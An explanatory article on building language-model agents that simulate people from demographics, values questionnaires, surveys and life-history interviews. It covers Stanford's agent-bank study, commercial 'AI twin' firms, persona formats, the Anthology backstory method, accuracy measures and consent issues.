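# Generative agent personas built from questionnaires and life histories

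## What a persona-based agent is and where the method came from

A generative agent is a large language model set up to answer questions and act as one simulated person. The researcher gives the model a description of that person, called a persona, and then presents it with a survey question, a product idea or a social situation. Social scientists use these agents to try out questionnaires and experiments, and companies use them to guess how customers will react to something they have not launched yet. Some personas contain only an age, a gender, a race and a political leaning, while others include the full transcript of a two-hour interview about someone's life. Much of the research examines how much the extra material improves the simulation.

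A prompt is the text that a language model receives and responds to, and the persona is the part of it that specifies whom the model should answer or act as. Different agents usually use the same model with different personas. Some agents also have a memory, a stored record of events from which the software picks items to add to later prompts.

Carol, an invented respondent, is answering a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful in dealing with them. If a model's prompt contains only the question and its two answer options, the model gives a default answer that can't be right or wrong about Carol or anyone else, because the prompt doesn't describe a person.

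If the prompt also says that the respondent is 52, female, white and politically moderate, the model can draw on whatever its training text contains about people like that, and its answer may well shift. But the prompt would be the same for every 52-year-old white moderate woman in the country, so nothing in it would distinguish Carol from the others.

Finally, the researchers could give the model a page of Carol's own answers to other questions instead of the four facts. She leaves a spare key with the neighbours, has hardly any confidence in Congress, thinks the courts are too lenient, and stopped lending money to her brother years ago. The trust question is not on the page, so the model has to infer her answer from the others. The researchers have Carol's real answer and can check the model's against it.

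Carol is the agent's source person, the real respondent it is based on. With only the four facts, the agent is a demographics-only agent; with the page of answers, it is a survey-based agent; with the transcript of an interview about her life, it would be an interview-based agent. A longer persona will almost certainly make the answer sound more like Carol, but that doesn't mean the answer will be correct more often.

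### From invented townspeople to real respondents

Researchers simulated people long before language models. They used agent-based models and wrote the rules of behaviour by hand. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that this made the results fairly easy to interpret. But it also confined the agents to situations the rules covered. Video game characters had the same limitation. A language model, trained on a vast amount of writing by and about people, can produce plausible behaviour in situations nobody scripted.

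In early work in survey research, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Out of One, Many*, 2022) turned the demographic details of real respondents to large American surveys into short first-person descriptions, then had the language model GPT-3 answer as each respondent. They called the procedure silicon sampling, and the pooled answers followed many of the patterns in the real surveys. They aimed to simulate sub-populations, and said explicitly that success at this does not imply the simulation of a specific individual. It is hard to see how it could with only demographics in the prompt.

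The term "generative agent" comes from a different line of work, closer to game design. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small town called Smallville, modelled loosely on the game *The Sims*, and populated it with 25 invented characters, each starting from a one-paragraph description. John Lin's description presents him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and his son Eddy, a music student, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The software split each description at its semicolons and stored each phrase as an initial memory. A system for memory, reflection and planning, using the version of ChatGPT available at the time, then ran the characters for two simulated days.

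Park and colleagues defined their agents as "computational software agents that simulate believable human behavior", and they tested how believable the agents were. They recruited 100 evaluators, each of whom watched a replay of one character's life and then ranked five sets of interview answers from most to least believable. The full system ranked first, above three versions with parts of the memory switched off and above a set of answers that crowdworkers had written in the character's voice after watching the same replay. The crowdworkers' answers did not score significantly better than those from the version with no access to memory.

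The researchers used one crowdworker per character as a check on basic competence, so although the agents ranked higher, we can infer little from that about how well a good novelist would do. The ranking also measures only how convincing the answers are, because there is no real John Lin whose answers anyone could look up. Park and colleagues acknowledged this, comparing their agents to animated Disney characters and disclaiming any suggestion of genuine agency.

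The next step combined the two approaches, taking real respondents from survey research and individual characters from Smallville. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer interviewed each of them for about two hours. The participants then filled in surveys and a personality inventory, played economic games for real money and took part in short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers created each interview-based agent by putting the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and instructing the model to imitate that person. For comparison, they also built agents of the same people from demographics alone, from a paragraph each participant had written about themselves,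 and from survey answers.

Each agent could be compared with the living person it was based on. Interview-based agents matched 69.4% of those people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, while demographics-only agents matched 60.4%.

This study first circulated in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, with simulations run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The current version has the longer title and reruns the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so its numbers differ from those in many articles about the original.

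### What "AgentBank" refers to

An agent bank is a stored collection of generative agents that researchers can question repeatedly. Stanford's is called AgentBank, a name that refers to two sets of agents that differ in almost every way that matters for a test.

Access to one set, the 1,052 interview-based agents, is restricted. Park and colleagues had good reason for caution, since a two-hour life story is very hard to anonymize. They replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, warned them that complete anonymity "remains challenging", and promised to honour requests for removal for 25 years. Participants consented to academic use only. Park and colleagues planned to give open access to aggregated answers on fixed tasks, but access to individual agents' answers on new tasks only after a review. Stanford has not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them. Academic researchers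 can apply for the participants' de-identified survey answers and the agents' answers to the same questions.

The other set is open to anyone. Stanford University's *genagents* code repository includes more than 3,000 agents that the team made from demographic information in the General Social Survey, with fictional names and addresses. Nobody interviewed these respondents for the project. The repository also includes one sample agent, which a researcher made from their own interview. All of these agents are meant as a starting point for exploring the software. A study that reports using "the Stanford agents" may therefore have used the demographics-only agents, in which case the accuracy figures for the interview-based agents do not apply to it.

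A separate dataset, also called *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is unrelated to personas. It contains more than 50,000 records of software agents doing tasks such as web shopping and programming.

### A believable character, an accurate copy, an accurate population

People build generative agents with three aims in mind, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

A believable character has to convince the people who interact with it, which human judges can assess. That is enough for a game or for rehearsing a difficult conversation. An accurate copy has to give the answers that one particular person would give. Checking this requires that person's real answers to questions that the persona does not already contain. An accurate population is a set of agents whose combined answers match the public's in percentages, spread and differences between groups.

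Agents that match more of the individuals they are based on can still produce a less accurate poll. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question and 40 would answer no. If all 100 agents say yes, they match 60 of their source persons, but the simulated poll shows 100% yes instead of 60%. If 60 agents picked at random say yes and the other 40 say no, the poll is exactly right, but the agents match only about 52 people on average, since (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52.

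The unanimous case can arise in practice. In silicon sampling, researchers normally send the model one persona at a time, treat each reply as a random draw from the answers such a person might give, and add up the draws. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test of whether a model trained to follow instructions can make such draws. The model returned the same answer in all 200 calls when told to produce one outcome per call, but it gave the correct split of 70 to 30 when asked in a single call to describe the distribution. So a model can contain the right information about a population and still produce the wrong poll, because it gives the most likely answer every time.

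Simulated group averages can also become more accurate when the prompt adds information that doesn't distinguish individuals within the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a paper on synthetic respondents in marketing research, cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding just a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied a lot between items. The label helps in comparing Norway with Hungary, but not in predicting how two Norwegians differ.

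Even excellent copies of individuals would make a poor population if they copied the wrong mix of people. The 1,052 participants in the Stanford study came fairly close to the national targets, but only 2.3% had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against 27.0%. Better interviews would not fix that, and although weighting the answers might help, each person's answers would strongly affect the results when a group has so few people.

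### Who uses the method in 2026

Generative agents have become a business, and some of the people who developed the method run its best-funded company. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who worked on both the Smallville and the agent-bank studies, cofounded that company, Simile. Robb Willer, a sociologist on the agent-bank study, holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst, who also worked on that study, cofounded a separate simulation company, Prior Foundry. Park and colleagues report that they designed the agent-bank study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. The consent terms bar Simile from using the 1,052 interviews in its products.

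In February 2026 Simile announced its first large funding round, $100 million led by the venture firm Index Ventures, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the company. A second round followed on July 30, when Greenoaks led a $200 million investment at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Simile's customers include the consultancy Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the pharmacy chain CVS Health, which in autumn 2025 used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to study how to get patients to take their medicine. *The Simulation Company*, a statement Simile made at the time of the first round, says that companies also use its agents to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of lawsuits and test policy changes. *Simulating Society at Scale* (Index Ventures, 2026), an enthusiastic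 account by an investor, describes customers moving from single forecasts to whole systems of employees, competitors and regulators.

Dina gives Simile's accuracy as 85–99%, based on the company's own figures. This range is hard to interpret without knowing which aim it refers to. It could mean that agents give the same answer as their source persons at least 85% of the time. That would be higher than the 79.5% of General Social Survey answers that participants in the Stanford study repeated after two weeks, though other questions may be easier. It could also be the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, like the 85% that Stanford HAI quotes for the original agents. Or it could measure how close the simulated percentages come to the real ones for a whole sample, which would tell us little about any individual twin, as the 100-person example above shows.

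Other firms in market research have their own versions. YouGov sells Parallax, which builds AI twins from the company's survey panel data and has real panel members verify the simulated output. The software firm PyMC Labs worked with Colgate-Palmolive on a method in which a model comments on a product in free text and software converts the comment into a rating based on its similarity to reference statements. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked the products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as people did when asked again, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*. This is a population-level result, which may be enough for a company choosing between products.

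The polling organization Gallup has been more guarded. About 1,000 members of its panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, and Gallup is testing agents built from those interviews with Simile's method. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter say the early results are close enough to human answers to justify continuing, particularly for questions near the interview topics. They rule out using simulated responses for Gallup's published population estimates. They still want to measure, among other things, how far accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and how quickly an agent goes out of date if the world changes and its source person isn't interviewed again.

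## Choosing what to ask: demographics, values, attitudes or a life history

Gallup's concern about questions that stray from the interview topics applies to every persona. An agent can draw only on its source person's answers and on what the model associates with people of that description. Sources of persona data vary enormously in price, from a few facts that a recruitment firm already has on file to a two-hour interview, and the expensive ones are not better for every purpose.

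### A few facts, or a paragraph

Demographic data is easy to collect. Firms that recruit survey participants usually already know their age, gender, race, education and region, and Park and colleagues got such details for their 1,052 participants from the recruitment panel. Asking participants directly takes a minute or two. The agents in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) have a fairly typical set: gender, age, political and religious affiliation, education, household income, and whether the person lives in a city. Where the researchers had a participant's answers to earlier questions, they added those too.

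Political affiliation, unlike the other items on that list, is closer to an opinion than to a demographic fact, and in the United States it helps predict many other opinions. In the agent-bank study, answers to 92 of the General Social Survey questions correlated with participants' ideology. A "demographic" persona that includes politics can therefore contain much more information than one that doesn't, so anyone judging a study should check whether its personas include it. Even with politics included, such a persona doesn't explain how the person came to think that way.

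An easy way to get more personal information is to have people describe themselves. Park and colleagues asked each participant for a short paragraph of the kind they might give a stranger. In one example, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions a working middle-class family, a liking for sports, travel and new restaurants, and a lot of kind friends. This gives some sense of the person, but it would be hard to guess from it what they think about the courts. On the General Social Survey, agents built from these paragraphs did no better than demographics-only agents.

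### Values questionnaires

With a few more minutes of questions, a researcher can find out what the respondent cares about. Persona studies often use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed to measure the ten basic values in his theory, including security, achievement and tradition. Respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate how much each one is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

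A woman taking the 40-item version reads, for example, one portrait that begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", which counts towards the value of self-direction, and another that begins "It is important to her to be rich", which counts towards power. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reprints both, each with a similar second sentence.

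*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this indirect format with questionnaires that make people reflect on moral principles in the abstract. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), judging one's similarity to a portrait also reduces the temptation to give the respectable answer. It's easier to admit being a bit like a woman who wants admiration than to admit craving it. The method still relies on self-report, and *Value Portrait* acknowledges that people do not always act on their values. A persona built from the answers of Carol, the invented respondent from earlier, would describe what she thinks she cares about.

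The versions differ in length and in how finely they divide the values:

| Version | Items | Values scored | Items per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIVI | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| TwIVI | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| European Social Survey version | 21 | 10 | 2, but 3 for universalism |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 10 | 3 to 6 |
| PVQ-RR (revised) | 57 | 19 | 3 |

Even the longest of these values questionnaires takes about ten minutes at ten seconds an item, but the short forms are a reasonable choice when a survey has little room. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* derives them from the answers of 38,049 people and reports that, in another 29,143, they kept the pattern of correlations found with the 40-item original. Those correlations are across thousands of people, whereas a persona depends on one person's scores. When a form has only one item per value, a single careless answer determines the whole score for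 that value.

Scoring starts with an average. For each value, the researcher takes the mean of the respondent's ratings on the items that belong to it. Some people rate nearly every portrait as like them, however, so the usual next step is to subtract the person's own mean across all the items. *AI and My Values* (2026) gives the formula for the 57-item version:

centred value = value mean − mean of all 57 ratings

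Suppose Carol averages 5.0 on self-direction and 4.0 over the whole questionnaire, so her centred score is +1.0. Dan also averages 5.0 on self-direction, but he averages 5.3 overall, so his centred score is −0.3. Independence is one of Carol's priorities, while it matters slightly less to Dan than most other things. Because each value has three items, the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so nobody can score high on every value.

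Centring suits a persona meant to convey priorities, but it removes information about Dan's general tendency to say yes, which may matter if his agent later has to fill in rating scales. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), the scoring manual for the revised questionnaire, specifies which analyses should use centred scores.

A scoring mistake can do more damage. In the 21-item version, higher answer codes mean less resemblance, with 6 meaning "not like me at all", so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends inverting them before scoring. If a researcher forgets, Carol's persona will describe someone with the opposite priorities, and the error will be easy to miss because the persona will still read well.

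*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses the 57-item version, completed by 959 Americans who also gave their age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. From these profiles, the researchers picked 152 that differed from one another as much as possible, eight for each value. This selection suits tests of whether a model adapts to very different users, but it would make a bad simulated poll because the 152 no longer resemble a cross-section of the public. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) pairs the 40-item version with questionnaires about donations, personality and everyday behaviour, to examine whether simulated people's values relate to their behaviour as real people's do.

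Values are very general. Carol's strong concern for security could fit several different opinions about gun permits, and her questionnaire contains nothing about her job, her health or her brother.

### Personality inventories and attitude surveys

Personality inventories take about as long. The standard framework, the Big Five, describes people by their openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the 44-item inventory that Park and colleagues used, participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. They reversed the scores of statements worded in the opposite direction, then averaged the items for each trait. The traits describe how someone tends to feel and behave. Two equally conscientious people can hold opposite views on abortion, so the inventory gives little direct help to an agent that has to answer political questions.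 Park and colleagues included these answers in their survey-based agents, alongside answers about attitudes.

Broad attitude surveys take longer, but their topics are the closest to those of most simulated polls. The core of the General Social Survey takes about 30 minutes. Park and colleagues used 177 of its multiple-choice questions and six numerical ones. The questions cover government spending, confidence in banks and the press, abortion, religion, race, spanking, job satisfaction and many other topics, including facts such as whether the respondent's mother worked.

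Other surveys cover a narrower topic or population in more depth. The American National Election Studies, which Argyle and colleagues used for silicon sampling, interview voters around presidential elections about parties, candidates and policies. The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) follows people aged 50 and over, with detailed questions on health, work, money and family. It would be a strong source for agents representing retired Europeans but no use for agents representing students.

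Despite its name, the World Values Survey is a general survey of beliefs and circumstances, carried out in dozens of countries, rather than a longer version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, turned its records into written profiles that include country, age and self-reported social class. In their largest simulation, a billion agents shared 10,000 profiles, about 100,000 agents to each. Using that many agents nearly eliminates chance variation between runs, but the simulation contains no more information about real people than the 10,000 records do.

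Written personal questions are a middle option between a survey and a full interview. For *MOSAIC*, a simulated social network, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) collected demographics from 204 participants and also asked about their hobbies, places they had lived, meaningful life events, financial habits and what they value in a friend. They modelled the questions on the Stanford study.

### The two-hour interview

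Park and colleagues took their interview script from the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States, partly to avoid tailoring the questions, even by accident, to the tests the agents would face. Their slightly shortened version has more than 100 questions, each with a time limit, and the limits add up to almost exactly two hours.

The interviewer opens with "a big question: tell me the story of your life". Participants have a little over ten minutes to describe their childhood, education, family, relationships and any major events. Later questions cover turning points, the neighbourhood, a typical week, encounters with the police, race, health, religion, debts and work. Participants get about five minutes for their political views, the same as for their partner and children. At the end they talk about what they hope for and what they value most.

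The AI voice interviewer, which introduces itself as Isabella and as an AI, conducts the conversation in steps:

1. OpenAI's text-to-speech model reads out a question from the script.
2. The participant answers aloud, and Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the answer.
3. GPT-4o decides whether to ask a follow-up question or go on to the next one in the script, within the time limit.

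If Carol mentioned that she had stopped lending money to her brother, GPT-4o could have Isabella, the AI interviewer, ask what happened. In a pilot, the AI interviewer's transcripts were as useful for prediction as those from trained human interviewers using the same script. That result is enough for someone building agents, but a sociologist might want other things from an interview, and Park and colleagues say such interviews do not replace qualitative research.

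The transcripts average 6,491 words, with a standard deviation of 2,541. A transcript one standard deviation above the average is more than twice as long as one a standard deviation below, so some agents are built from far more text than others.

The survey firm Bovitz recruited the participants in the summer of 2024, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. This is not a random sample of the public. Quotas can balance these groups, but they can't correct for other differences between the public and people who will join a panel, talk to a computer in English for two hours and come back two weeks later. Besides the shortage of people without a high school degree, the sample also had too many women (56.4% against a target of 50.9%) and too few Southerners (30.2% against 38.0%).

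Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or roughly $20 an hour. Half of them finished the survey part within 55 minutes. They could also win a bonus based on one of the economic games. For 1,052 people, the basic payments total about $63,000, before the recruitment firm's fees and the second round.

Park and colleagues think this expense makes sense when researchers will use the same agents for many purposes. They add that an interview about fashion would not be worth its cost if the agents will later be asked about fitness. A company with one narrow question would probably do better to spend the money on a short questionnaire about it.

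### What people bring up and what they leave out

In a survey, everyone takes a position on every topic. Carol ticks a box about the courts and a box about space exploration, and the two answers look equally strong in the data even if she has been angry about sentencing for years and never thinks about space. In an interview, she might spend most of her time on her brother and mention the courts once. Her choice of topics and the time she spends on each are information that the survey lacks unless the researchers also asked how important each topic was to her. Treating all the answers as equally important can cause problems when agents talk to one another.

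The contrast is not absolute, because an interview script with questions about policing and vaccination brings up those topics whether or not they were on the person's mind. Silence is also ambiguous. Carol may say nothing about space exploration because she doesn't care about it or because nobody asked.

Interviews leave out many of a person's opinions. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to 150 General Social Survey questions. On average, a transcript contained 10.5% of a person's answers outright, and 41.4% including those a reader could infer with reasonable confidence. The larger figure was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour, 26% for political attitudes and votes, and 24% for social and moral attitudes. A model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between facts and attitudes is very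 wide. When the model searched the same people's other survey answers instead, it found or could infer 54.8% of the answers.

Interviews are stronger on a person's work, background and religion, while surveys are stronger on attitudes. This helps explain why the two predicted about equally well in that study, and better when combined.

Coverage of personality is similarly uneven. Transcripts stated or implied 84% of the answers on neuroticism, compared with 29% for openness. The high figure for neuroticism is unsurprising, since many of the questions concern stress, health and difficult periods.

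In the economic games, participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the model found any basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. Surveys and inventories are similarly limited because they also record what people say about themselves. Park and colleagues suggest asking people to divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, or recording what they do on their computers, with their consent.

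### Consent and access

Pseudonyms give limited protection when the interview covers the participant's date of birth, city of birth, the city they lived in at 16 and their parents' jobs, along with diagnoses, debts, drug use and arrests. The interview may also cover the arrests and illnesses of relatives and friends, who never agreed to take part.

For these reasons, consent has to cover more than the interview. Before the first question, Isabella told participants that researchers would share the content with other scientists, and asked anyone who objected to stop. Participants' 25-year right to withdraw also affects how a team stores its agents. If an agent consists of a transcript in a prompt, the team can delete the transcript and any summaries of it. Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model on participants' interviews. Deletion is much harder in that case, because removing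 one person's influence for certain would mean retraining the model without that person's interview.

Access to the finished agents is a separate privacy risk, because a user could extract private details by asking an agent enough probing questions, without seeing the transcript. In Park and colleagues' worst case, someone manipulates an agent into making defamatory statements and attributes them to the real participant. Under their original two-level plan, the transcripts stay on a Stanford server and researchers send in questions. Even the open level, which provides combined results, requires a signed usage agreement, though researchers can propose new questions for it. Researchers who want individual agents' answers have to explain their project's purpose and the harm it might do to participants.

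The plan also includes an audit log of all use, and the team can tighten access if it finds problems. Combined results protect participants better, but they don't work for simulations in which individual agents interact. Researchers planning these simulations, which are the most ambitious, therefore need the riskiest kind of access.

### Reusing public survey records

Many builders start from existing surveys instead, as the Stanford team did for its openly available demographic agents. They don't have to recruit or pay anyone, the survey organization has already removed names and addresses, and the sample is often better than a quota sample. For a simulated population, this may well be the best choice.

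But the questions in an existing survey are fixed. If it contains nothing about taking medicine, the researcher can't go back and ask, either to improve the persona or to check the agent's answer. Nor can the researcher question the same people two weeks later to measure how consistent their answers are, although some surveys, including parts of the General Social Survey, have questioned the same people again after a couple of years. An agent built from a 2018 interview will also have the opinions that the respondent held in 2018.

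Public release doesn't settle consent either. Respondents agreed to let researchers analyse their answers, usually as part of a large table, and most did so before anyone could turn a row of that table into a character that answers new questions in the first person. Inventing a name and address for the agent makes it harder to trace back to the respondent, but its opinions and circumstances are still those of a real person.

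## Turning the answers into a persona and putting questions to it

A survey file stores each respondent as a row of codes. A language model needs text, so researchers have to choose how to put the row into words. Some of the usual methods add details about the respondent that nobody collected.

### Carol in five formats

Suppose Carol's row contains ten answers. The last two are her ratings of portraits from a values questionnaire.

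| Question | Carol's answer |
|---|---|
| Age | 52 |
| Gender | Female |
| Race | White |
| Political views | Moderate |
| Does anyone else have a key to your home? | Yes, the neighbours |
| Do you lend money to relatives? | I stopped lending to my brother years ago |
| How much confidence do you have in the people running Congress? | Hardly any |
| Do the courts in your area treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough? | Not harshly enough |
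| It is important to her to live in secure surroundings | Very much like me |
| Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her | Like me |

The held-out question, whose answer stays out of the persona so that it can serve as a test, is still whether most people can be trusted.

The shortest format is a list of attributes:

> Age 52; female; white; moderate; neighbours have her key; no longer lends to her brother; confidence in Congress: low; courts: too lenient; security: high; creativity: fairly high.

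A list is easy to produce and check, but shortening the answers has removed some of their detail. Carol picked the lowest option for Congress, but the list has only "low". She was thinking of her local courts, while the list seems to be about courts in general. "Security" could now mean a safe street, a steady job or a strong army.

Template sentences keep more of the wording. Here they address the model in the second person:

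> You are a 52-year-old white woman with moderate political views. Your neighbours have a key to your home. You stopped lending money to your brother years ago. You have hardly any confidence in the people running Congress. You think the courts in your area do not treat criminals harshly enough. A woman who values secure surroundings is very much like you. A woman who values new ideas and creativity is like you.

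The software uses the same sentences for every respondent and changes only the answers, so two personas differ only where the respondents' answers do. But someone has to write a sentence for every possible answer, which is easy for ten questions and tedious for 177.

The researcher can avoid that work by pasting in the raw questions and answers:

> How much confidence do you have in the people running Congress? (A great deal, only some, hardly any.) You answered: hardly any. Do the courts in your area treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough? You answered: not harshly enough. [And so on for the other eight.]

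Question-and-answer pairs are the longest and most exact of the three formats, because the model also gets the options Carol turned down. Park and colleagues used them for the survey-based agents in the agent-bank study.

So far the model has received only what Carol said. That changes when a model writes a biography from her attributes. The one below is made up to show the typical style, with italics for every detail that isn't in her answers:

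> Carol, 52, *grew up in a small town in Ohio* and *runs the front desk of a dental practice*. She is *divorced, with two grown sons*, and her neighbours, *whom she has known for twenty years*, keep a key to her house. She stopped lending money to her brother years ago, *after he didn't pay her back for a truck*. She is a political moderate *who votes for the person, not the party*. She has hardly any confidence in Congress and thinks the local courts go too easy on criminals, *especially since someone broke into her garage*. Feeling safe at home matters a great deal to her, and *at weekends she paints watercolours*.

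This version is the easiest to read but the least reliable. It omits her race, turns her creativity rating into a hobby, and invents a burglary. The burglary is the worst addition because it bears directly on the held-out question, and may well lead the model to answer that one can't be too careful with people.

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) includes a biography that a model wrote from five facts about a survey respondent: he was white, male, 65 or older, had a postgraduate degree, and had a household income between $10,000 and $20,000. The model made him a retired university teacher, married with three children and several grandchildren, who hikes, cycles and photographs wildlife. These invented details suggest a comfortable retirement, but a man with that income may be struggling to pay his rent.

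In the fifth format, the model gets Carol's attributes and then answers life-history questions in character, and the researcher saves its answers as the persona. Asked for the story of her life, the simulated Carol might begin like this:

> *I was born outside Dayton, the older of two. Dad drove a delivery truck and Mom worked nights at the hospital, so I more or less raised my brother. That's why it took me so long* to stop lending him money. *He never paid back a cent, and then he didn't come to Dad's funeral.* The neighbours have my key. *They're more like family than he is, these days.*

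A hundred questions like that would produce a transcript as long as a real participant's, but it would contain no information about the real Carol beyond her ten answers. Someone judging a study that used "interviews" should therefore check whether real people or personas answered the questions.

Once a guess about Carol's life is part of the persona, the model treats it as a fact in every later answer, and such details can shift the results of a whole simulated poll. The model still has to guess when a question goes beyond her data, but each of those guesses affects only one answer. Adding invented details to the persona helps when the goal is a believable character, who needs a stable past, but the plain formats are safer for a copy of Carol. If prose is necessary (prose and bullet points can lead to different behaviour when agents talk to one another), the builder can at least check each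 sentence against the answers and delete whatever has no source.

### Anthology: writing the life stories first

Invented detail is easier to justify when the aim is an accurate population, because a thousand different life stories might restore some of the variety that a prompt with only four demographic facts leaves out. However, a model that starts from the demographics tends to write similar stories. In Moon and colleagues' method, Anthology, the model therefore writes the life stories first, without any instructions about who is speaking, and the researchers work out the demographics afterwards.

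1. A base model writes the backstories. A base model has only learned to continue text and has not had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The prompt asks the speaker's age, where they grew up, what made them who they are, and what they care about and enjoy. OpenAI's davinci-002 produced most of the variety simply by continuing this prompt with plenty of randomness, and the published collection has about 10,000 stories.
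2. A model answers a demographic questionnaire as the narrator of each story. Many stories never mention income or education, so the researchers ask each question several times and record how often each answer comes up.
3. The software matches each real respondent in the target survey with a backstory.
4. The researchers add the respondent's real demographics to the matched story, and a base model answers the survey with both in its prompt.

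The matching rule multiplies probabilities. For a respondent with known traits and a backstory with estimated ones:

match weight = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × … × P(trait k)

If a backstory's narrator came out as aged 50–64 in 90% of the tries, as female in all of them and as white in 80%, the story's weight for Carol is 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.72. A story whose narrator always came out as male would have a weight of zero for her, even if everything else matched.

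Moon and colleagues tried two ways of using the weights. Greedy matching gives each respondent the backstory with the highest weight, even if several respondents share it. The other method finds the best overall set of pairs in which no two respondents share a backstory. Greedy matching came closer to the real answers in all six comparisons, probably because 10,000 backstories are too few to give every respondent a good one of their own.

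A match with a good weight can still be a bad one. In one backstory that the software matched with respondents earning under $30,000 a year, the narrator has spent 15 years in marketing at the broadcaster SiriusXM. After step 4, the model has to reconcile that career with a very low income.

The stories are much less formulaic than the biography of the retired teacher. One narrator came from the Dominican Republic at three, grew up in Queens and likes to sit alone near the back of a cinema because other people talk. In a comparison of 100 stories, the natural backstories varied about as much as personal essays by real people, while the ones written from demographics were more alike. But Moon and colleagues used a chat model to write the second kind, because base models' stories sometimes contradicted the demographics they were given. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the chat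 model rather than from starting with demographics.

The main test simulated three surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, using six to eight questions from each. The base models Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B answered the questions. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers, which measures how much the answers would have to shift along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Lower is better.

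| Persona | Llama: food and medicine | Llama: politics | Llama: AI | Mixtral: food and medicine | Mixtral: politics | Mixtral: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Backstory written from demographics | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Natural backstory, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
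| Two random halves of the real sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Moon and colleagues summarize their 2024 results as improvements of up to 18% in matching the distribution of answers and 27% in consistency, meaning how closely the correlations between answers resemble those among real people. The paper also gives these two percentages as the difference between greedy and random matching, so they seem to show the benefit of matching the stories well rather than the benefit of stories over simpler personas. Compared with the better of the two plain formats, natural backstories reduced the distance from the real answers by roughly 3% to 10% with Llama. With Mixtral, they helped in one survey and did worse than template sentences in the other two. Every method was at least two and a half times as far from the real answers as one half of the human sample was from the other.

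The personas in the top two rows contain the same demographic facts in different formats. With Mixtral, the question-and-answer version was 67% further from the real answers than the other in the AI survey, but with Llama it was slightly closer in the survey on food and medicine. A format that works well with one model can do badly with another, so it is worth trying two or three before running a large study.

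Anthology would be poorly suited to copying Carol, because it would attach her age, gender and race to the invented life of another woman. Moon and colleagues don't propose it for that purpose, and they say a backstory is not enough to simulate a given person fully.

### Base models or chatbots

All the models in the table are base models. The instruction-trained versions of Llama and Mixtral did far worse on the food and medicine survey. With natural backstories and greedy matching, the distance for Llama rose from 0.227 to 0.413. Moon and colleagues suspect that instruction training pushes a model towards a single personality. That would fit the fact that instruction-trained models tend to give the most likely answer every time.

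Minwoo Kang, who worked on Anthology, has since generalized this in *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), arguing that many reported failures of simulated people come from asking an assistant to play a role. In Kang's view, a base model can continue text in the voice of any of the enormous number of people whose writing it learned from, but assistant training suppresses the vagueness and variety of real speech.

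The later work also uses longer backstories. A base model answers several interview questions in turn, and an instruction-trained model rejects answers that don't fit the rest of the story. Agents with these backstories reproduced some patterns of American partisanship, including party supporters' exaggerated ideas of how the other side sees them. In the dictator and trust games, where players decide how much money to give to someone else, the agents favoured their own party, as human players do.

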